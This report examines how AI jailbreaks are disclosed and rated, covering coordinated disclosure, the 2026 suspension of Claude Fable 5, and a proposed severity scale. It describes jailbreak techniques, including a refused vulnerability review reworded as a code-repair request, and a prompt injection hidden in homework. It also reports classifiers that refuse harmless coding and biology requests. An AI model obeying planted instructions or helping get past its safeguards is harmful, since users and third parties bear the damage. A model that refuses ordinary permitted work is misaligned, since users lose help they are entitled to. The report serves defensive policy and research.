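# Reporting and managing AI jailbreaks: disclosure practices, standards and the roles of developers, security agencies and lawmakers

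## What a jailbreak is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Britain's security agencies call it a "safeguard bypass". Finding one raises the questions of whom to tell, who judges how serious it is, who must fix it, and how much anyone may publish. Software companies and security researchers worked out answers to the same questions for ordinary software flaws over about three decades. In their practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Much of the current debate about jailbreaks is over how far that practice fits AI models.

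Outside researchers, including academics, staff of safety organizations and hobbyists, search for jailbreaks and report or publish what they find. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the models, receive the reports and control the safeguards. Security agencies test models and advise governments. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes British government specialists who help developers find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Lawmakers decide what legal risks researchers face when they test models, and what developers must do about the results.

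### Jailbreaks, safeguards and prompt injection

A developer might train a tutoring model to refuse to write pupils' essays. If the model refuses a pupil's request for an essay but writes it when some extra wording is added to the same request, that wording is a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly describes jailbreaks as additional content wrapped around a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

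A jailbreak is universal if the same technique works across many different harmful requests, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. For the tutor, wording that extracts essays, lab reports and take-home exams would be universal, while wording that works only for an essay on one novel would be narrow. People disagree, though, about how broadly a technique must work to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, calls a technique universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most test questions in a single field, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CNAS gives a much broader example, the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days, which unlocked answers on almost any subject. A technique that works throughout one field but nowhere else is universal by Anthropic's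 definition, but someone going by the CNAS example might well call it narrow.

Refusal training is the safeguard most users encounter, but developers also add others. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The tutor's developer might use one to check each exchange and block any reply that looks like a finished essay. In one version of Anthropic's system, a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and sends about a tenth of them to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse, ban offenders, and limit some capabilities to users whose identity they have checked. A technique that works on the model alone may therefore fail on the public product.

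Prompt injection is a different problem, although people often use the term when they mean jailbreaking, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak the user misuses the model. In a prompt injection a third party hijacks a model that someone else is using. Suppose a teacher asks an AI assistant to summarize pupils' homework, and one pupil has hidden a line in the document that tells the assistant to recommend top marks. The teacher has done nothing wrong and is the one who suffers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, puts the boundary in the same place: the main user mounts a jailbreak, while a third party mounts an "indirect" prompt injection by planting instructions in material that the model will read. (NIST also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user supplies the overriding instructions, and this does little to keep the terms apart.)

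The distinction affects reporting because an injection harms the customer, so it resembles a conventional security hole. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that injection flaws in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, are listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks fit that catalog much less easily.

### From private report to public advisory

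CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures between people who find flaws and software makers since 1988. Its procedure shows how disclosure ordinarily works. Suppose a researcher finds that a library for opening image files mishandles one kind of malformed picture, so an attacker could craft a file that runs commands on the computer that opens it. Many companies have built the library into their products.

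The researcher can write to the library's maker (the "vendor") directly or ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's analysts try to verify the report, and they may decline even a valid one if the severity is low or staff are short. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and plan a publication date, typically 45 days after their first attempt to contact the vendor. During this period, called the embargo, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret so that the vendor can repair it. The vendor writes a patch, a small change to the code that removes the flaw, and CERT/CC helps test it if necessary. Where possible, companies whose products contain the library receive the patch privately before publication.

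If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to alert the companies downstream, and then publishes anyway. The parties may negotiate a later publication date, and CERT/CC may publish sooner if it sees significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. The researcher still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

Before publication, the flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages. CERT/CC assigns the number unless the vendor has authority to issue its own. The vendor and researcher see a draft of the advisory, usually one to two weeks before publication. On the agreed day, CERT/CC may publish the advisory, which it calls a Vulnerability Note, and the vendor and researcher typically publish their own accounts. The National Vulnerability Database,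 a US government service, then lists the flaw.

According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in that database also names the affected products in a standard format, classifies the underlying type of weakness, and scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). So a hospital's IT staff can look up the image library's flaw, check whether they run an affected version, and decide how soon to install the patch.

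The alternative is for the researcher to publish everything immediately. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. A serious argument for immediate publication is that a vendor who faces no publicity may never fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure keeps some of that pressure on the vendor by setting a publication date in advance. Pressure from outsiders seems to work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper that proposes a shared reporting system for AI, cites research in which disclosure by third parties greatly sped up companies' release of patches. If a vendor denies that the flaw exists, publication is the researcher's main recourse even under the coordinated model.

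Many companies also run a bug bounty, which BSA, a software industry association, defines as a formal program that gives finders incentives to identify and report vulnerabilities in a vendor's products. The vendor usually sets the scope, or what it will accept reports about, and pays for reports that qualify. This can benefit both sides, but the company, unlike CERT/CC, is judging faults in its own product. Some bounties also require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these contracts, which may have no end date, are eroding the older norm of an embargo that lasts a few months. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

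### How far the analogy holds

Cattell and colleagues argued early on that AI needs its own version of this system. The CVE catalog defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many complaints about AI models fall outside that definition, so Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behavior outside the stated intent and scope of the model's design. A developer would publish that intent and scope, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behavior violated them.

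Part of their argument is that flaws in a model are harder to fix. The vendor of the image library can find the faulty lines and change them. A model's behavior comes from training, and no particular line makes it answer a harmful request, so the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for. It is also harder to tell whether a flaw exists. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless, while a report of an easily repeated way to get any message past the filter is valuable. A jailbreak report is likewise more valuable if it describes a repeatable method, but the model's answer may vary from one attempt to the next. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, outsiders often cannot see which version they are using, and they can no longer reproduce the fault once the developer has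 changed something.

The institutions that track software flaws had already struggled with such cases. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past a machine-learning malware detector sold by Cylance. CERT issued a Vulnerability Note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number. The timetable of coordinated disclosure, however, has carried over to AI without much trouble. In 2023, researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, a standard interval in software security.

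Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, think that the difference in kind between AI and software vulnerabilities is overstated. They accept that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, but point out that the same is true of some software vulnerabilities. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure and too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the specific attacks they know of and add layers of defense that make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a type of jailbreak as a class of weakness that stays open, and each working version as a separate vulnerability that the developer can close. Software security already has separate catalogs for types of weakness and individual flaws. Several of the paper's contributors work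 at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, so they are recommending an extension of arrangements their own institute is involved in, but the comparison with Spectre is sound regardless of where they work.

The parties disagree about how quickly a developer can close a class of jailbreaks. Google has said that disclosure programs do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class after being given a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper written partly by researchers at Anthropic, provides the evidence for this. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about a thousand variations on each strategy, and the researchers used these, together with harmless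 requests, to retrain the classifier that screened incoming messages. Averaged over three models, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6 percent. The success rate of altered versions that had not been used in developing the defense fell by 93.6 percent.

These effects are large, but the experiment used 2024 models and assumed that a developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. In practice, a developer may not notice for some time, and one answer might be enough for the worst kinds of misuse. The method also needs an example jailbreak to start from. Outside reports supply that example, so they are more useful than Google's position implies.

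Fixing known classes of jailbreak also guarantees little about new ones. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack Anthropic's newer classifiers for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight CBRN questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would. This was the developer's own test, in one field. An earlier version had also held up in the bounty program, but expert testers outside the program later found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. A developer can therefore reasonably promise to fix a reported technique, but cannot promise that no others exist.

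Fixing a jailbreak can inconvenience honest users in a way that patching the image library normally would not. A good patch for the library leaves their pictures alone, but a stricter classifier may stop the tutoring model from commenting on a paragraph that the pupil wrote unaided. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, and the newer system flagged 0.05 percent in a trial that ran alongside the live service. Engineering can ease the tradeoff but has not removed it, and a developer in a hurry may simply make the classifier stricter. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards, knowing that harmless requests would sometimes set them off. A developer responding to a jailbreak report therefore has to decide how much to inconvenience other users, as well as how to stop the attack.

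Some jailbreaks are transferable, NIST's term for those that work on models other than the one they were first found on. Similarly, a flaw in a software image library affects every product that contains the library, but the affected companies share code and can check whether they use it. Rival AI developers may have no component in common and still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, and they can only find out by trying it on each model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that several parties may have to share in the repair, and recommends coordination centers that pass reports to everyone concerned. But CERT/CC warns that embargoed information about ordinary software flaws is more likely to leak as more people learn of it. This warning will also be relevant to AI, because a tool released in July 2026 now routes reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

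Who can apply the fix depends on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, a change to the safeguards can reach every user at once, which is easier than persuading millions of people to install a patch. Models with open weights are much harder to fix than ordinary software. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and once a developer has published them, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's classifiers. Releasing a safer version later doesn't change those copies. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties for such models. An embargo is meant to allow time for a repair, which may not be possible here, but the delay can still give other people time to prepare, for instance by securing the systems that an attacker might target.

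The severity of a jailbreak depends on the model's knowledge and capabilities. The same technique might be trivial on a weak model but dangerous on one that can plan a cyberattack. Unlike an ordinary vulnerability, which damages the system that contains it, a jailbreak can harm people who have never used the model, even if the model keeps working normally and no data is exposed. NIST therefore lists "misuse enablement" as a separate aim of attackers, alongside disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing information.

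A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. A severity score therefore has to account for the quality of the answers and how much they add to what an attacker could get elsewhere, and CVSS has no obvious place for either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI left open how to judge severity when they endorsed public programs for reporting safeguard bypasses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported. Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, but only after a dispute over how serious one was had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

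## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from letting foreign nationals use it, the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Officials acted after hearing that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, then restored it on July 1 with a stricter classifier. The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was and whether the company had refused to fix it.

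### From release to shutdown and back

Fable 5 is one of two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released it to the general public with strong safeguards. The other version, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to the same abilities.

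Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). However, CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own report, UK AISI had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer autonomous tasks within days. The government still approved the release, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

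On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks out of Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but also a competitor, so its interests were mixed. It may not have volunteered the finding. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private, Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic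 before telling the government, as a finder would under coordinated disclosure.

Accounts of the next day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Fortune's source, who knew Anthropic's side of the dispute, said that officials abruptly set a 90-minute deadline for taking the model down and had not mentioned a threat to national security before then. The 90-minute deadline could have come at the end of a longer argument, but a day of persuasion is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no earlier warning.

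The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users and left its older models running. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been calling Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost it for their American staff too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool that called either model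 and check who could reach it.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

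Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and it restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). A later report by S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as only a partial reversal, which does not match Anthropic's account.

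### Who issued the order, and on what authority

The Commerce Department issued the order, signed by Lutnick, as an "is informed" letter. Such letters let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. They take effect at once, without public rulemaking. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

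Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

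Neither provision clearly applies to people who only use a model. The weights of Fable 5 stay on the servers that run it, and users send requests and receive answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

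The government might reply that access to Fable 5 amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model one.

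Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument, that answers are themselves controlled technology when they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. It is also hard to see how a rule about military intelligence in a few countries supports a ban on every foreign national. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

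### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of the Amazon paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and says the researchers' paper doesn't describe a jailbreak.

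Anthropic later reported that in one instance the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which is less helpful to the company's case. This may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair is meant to stop. Defenders and officials can therefore disagree about whether the same code is a quality check or a weapon.

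David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's version on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

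Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. But in the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. The company apparently had the technical evidence by Friday evening, though not from the government, and had to guess which parts worried officials.

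CNAS partly supports Sacks on the alleged refusal. Its brief of June 26 states that the department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". CNAS gives no source and may be drawing on the two sides' public statements. Still, Amodei reportedly told officials that the problem was a narrow bypass, and nobody disputes that he kept the model online until the order arrived. It remains unsettled whether he refused to fix the flaw or only refused to take the model down while his staff looked into it. Four House members from both parties put nearly the same question to Lutnick on June 18. Their twelve questions, listed in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), include whether the department had asked the developer to fix the problem voluntarily and how long it had allowed.

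A person familiar with the matter told the news outlet Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, but that is much weaker than evidence that a group had gained access, and no such evidence is public.

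Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to find out how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

This result has limited independent support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi and others could reproduce the findings (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). But Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. She had read it, but doesn't claim to have rerun the tests. Without an independent rerun,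 the result depends on Anthropic's own account. It is plausible, given how many security professionals found it unsurprising, and it suggests that the demonstrated gain was small. It is weaker evidence of what the same technique might have drawn from Fable 5 on harder targets, such as unknown flaws in well-tested software, where Mythos-class models are supposed to be unusually strong.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

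Anthropic's defense also depends on how it sets its classifiers. They are meant to block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests that either an attacker or a defender might make, such as one to look for vulnerabilities in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request is still blocked if the system misjudges it slightly. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

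A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifier but obtain only what the developer never thought dangerous. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it reaches only the margin, or sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it, and puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in this category. The reasoning is sound, but the Amazon case is close to the edge of the category, because Anthropic itself gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and the researchers also got one demonstration of an exploit.

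Anthropic insisted that the bypass was minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Variations on it may get through more often, as they did in the experiments by Peng and colleagues.

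The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is hard to avoid because the technique consisted largely of asking the model to repair code, which programmers often do. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase. Within days of the model's return, users complained that it was more restrictive on coding tasks and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms in the following weeks. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would mainly hurt defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did. Large organizations may avoid the problem by qualifying for Mythos 5, but most organizations that need help will not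 qualify.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If the retest is right, an attacker may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, and the new classifier did more to end the dispute than to reduce the danger.

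Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This judgment appears to be public only in Anthropic's words. A likely reason is that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, which the Wall Street Journal reported and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

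CAISI's view of the old safeguards would be especially valuable because the order implied that they were inadequate. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call from Amazon. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. If CAISI did assess the risk before June 12, its findings would show whether it changed its mind within three weeks or never thought the safeguards weak.

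### The case for and against the order

The best argument for the suspension is the need to act quickly. A credible company had told officials that the safeguards keeping the public from a very capable hacking tool could be bypassed. If that was true, each day of debate gave foreign intelligence services another day to exploit the flaw, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken suspension. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney argues that the conservative choice is to suspend quickly and broadly, then settle the technical merits afterwards. Anthropic had itself warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos, and Amodei had argued only days earlier that the government should have the power to block unacceptably dangerous models.

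Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism, and critics thought the order showed both. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Its relations with Anthropic were already hostile. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export controls on frontier models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether national security was the real motive. Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

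Moussouris also objects to the order's substance, arguing that defenders lost their best tool while attackers could turn to GPT-5.5 or to foreign models beyond the reach of US export controls. She compares the order with the 2013 controls on "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. The wording of those controls was so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

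The order may also make companies less willing to share what they know about jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, predicted that developers would talk less to the government about potential vulnerabilities because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Finders may also become more cautious if a report meant to get a flaw fixed can lead to customers losing access to the product.

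On the public evidence, a suspension of a few days is much easier to defend than an 18-day one. Anthropic claimed on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match what the jailbreak had produced, and officials with a copy of the Amazon paper could have checked that over a weekend. The officials may hold unpublished evidence, for example about Chinese access, which would strengthen their case considerably.

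### Toward a standing process

CNAS concluded that the government needed a permanent way to handle jailbreak reports. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency jointly receive each report, reproduce the attack and variations on it, and test it on models from across the industry. They would judge its severity on four axes, share information within the government, and authorize public disclosure. For a modest problem, the developer might only patch the jailbreak, while for worse ones it might correct its safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, or withdraw the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own security. CNAS also wants the two agencies to meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

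This process would have addressed the main factual dispute over Fable 5, since a neutral body, rather than Anthropic, would have run the comparison with other models. The power to authorize disclosure is more troubling. If an agency could withhold permission, finders would no longer be free to publish, and slow developers would face less pressure. The agency would also sometimes be deciding whether to reveal its own mistakes.

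Part of the proposal exists as a set of promises by one company. On June 30 Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the appropriate officials, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat intelligence reports before publication.
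- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment gives officials regular jailbreak reports, but the developer still decides which jailbreaks are significant. Anthropic separately opened a reporting program on the bounty platform HackerOne and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It also called for binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

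The government's nearest equivalent to the CNAS proposal is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. Moussouris describes its job as coordinating scans, validating findings and prioritizing repairs across open-source software and critical infrastructure. Those are tasks for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, provides for voluntary sharing of models before release, which would not help much with a jailbreak found afterwards.

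It is unclear whether, by late 2026, any agency had taken on the work that CNAS described. Kessler told the House in July that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they stayed outside the voluntary arrangement.

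## The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the officials who suspended its Claude Fable 5 model had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In the first days of July 2026, with the model back online, Anthropic published an early draft of a shared scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, among the partners in the work.

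Developers need a severity scale because they can't stop every jailbreak and have to choose which to deal with first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A severity scale has to measure how much harm the remaining jailbreaks can do, which the proof doesn't establish.

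### What Fable 5 should refuse

A severity score is meaningful only if it is clear what the model should refuse. Anthropic set this out in the same post by sorting cybersecurity requests into four categories.

Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as making ransomware, debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems, and moving stolen data out of a network. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block all of it, even though defenders regularly use some of the same techniques, such as evading detection software, to test their own systems.

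The high-risk dual use category covers the everyday work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. They write exploits, turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, and move from one machine to the next, much as a criminal would. The difference is who is doing it and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't easily tell from the request. Anthropic blocks this category too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

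Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction because they fall within Fable 5's safety margin. Any block in the last category, benign use, is probably a false alarm. This category includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, and taking malware apart to see how it works.

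The search for vulnerabilities therefore falls into two categories, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, and to let it find and fix the rest. The boundary changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. It is also hard to apply, because a classifier would have to estimate from the request how well hidden a vulnerability is before anyone has found it.

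A jailbreak can exploit the overlap between categories. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign, and the Amazon researchers got their results by asking Fable 5 to repair code. Some other tricks fall outside the scheme. The cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud or cheating at games, and Anthropic doesn't try to stop users from extracting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) because it publishes those instructions itself.

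### The four axes and the total

Assessors grade a jailbreak by scoring it on four axes. The first two cover what an attacker gets from it, and the other two cover how soon it could become a problem in practice.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
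| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | A skilled user does much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

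Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to get working, but then has the model write an exploit that would have taken a professional hacker months, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A sentence that anyone can paste into the chat, but that yields only what a free scanner would have reported, scores low on capability gain and high on ease. Ease also depends on reliability. In an earlier outline of the scale, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, a technique scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it needs many retries.

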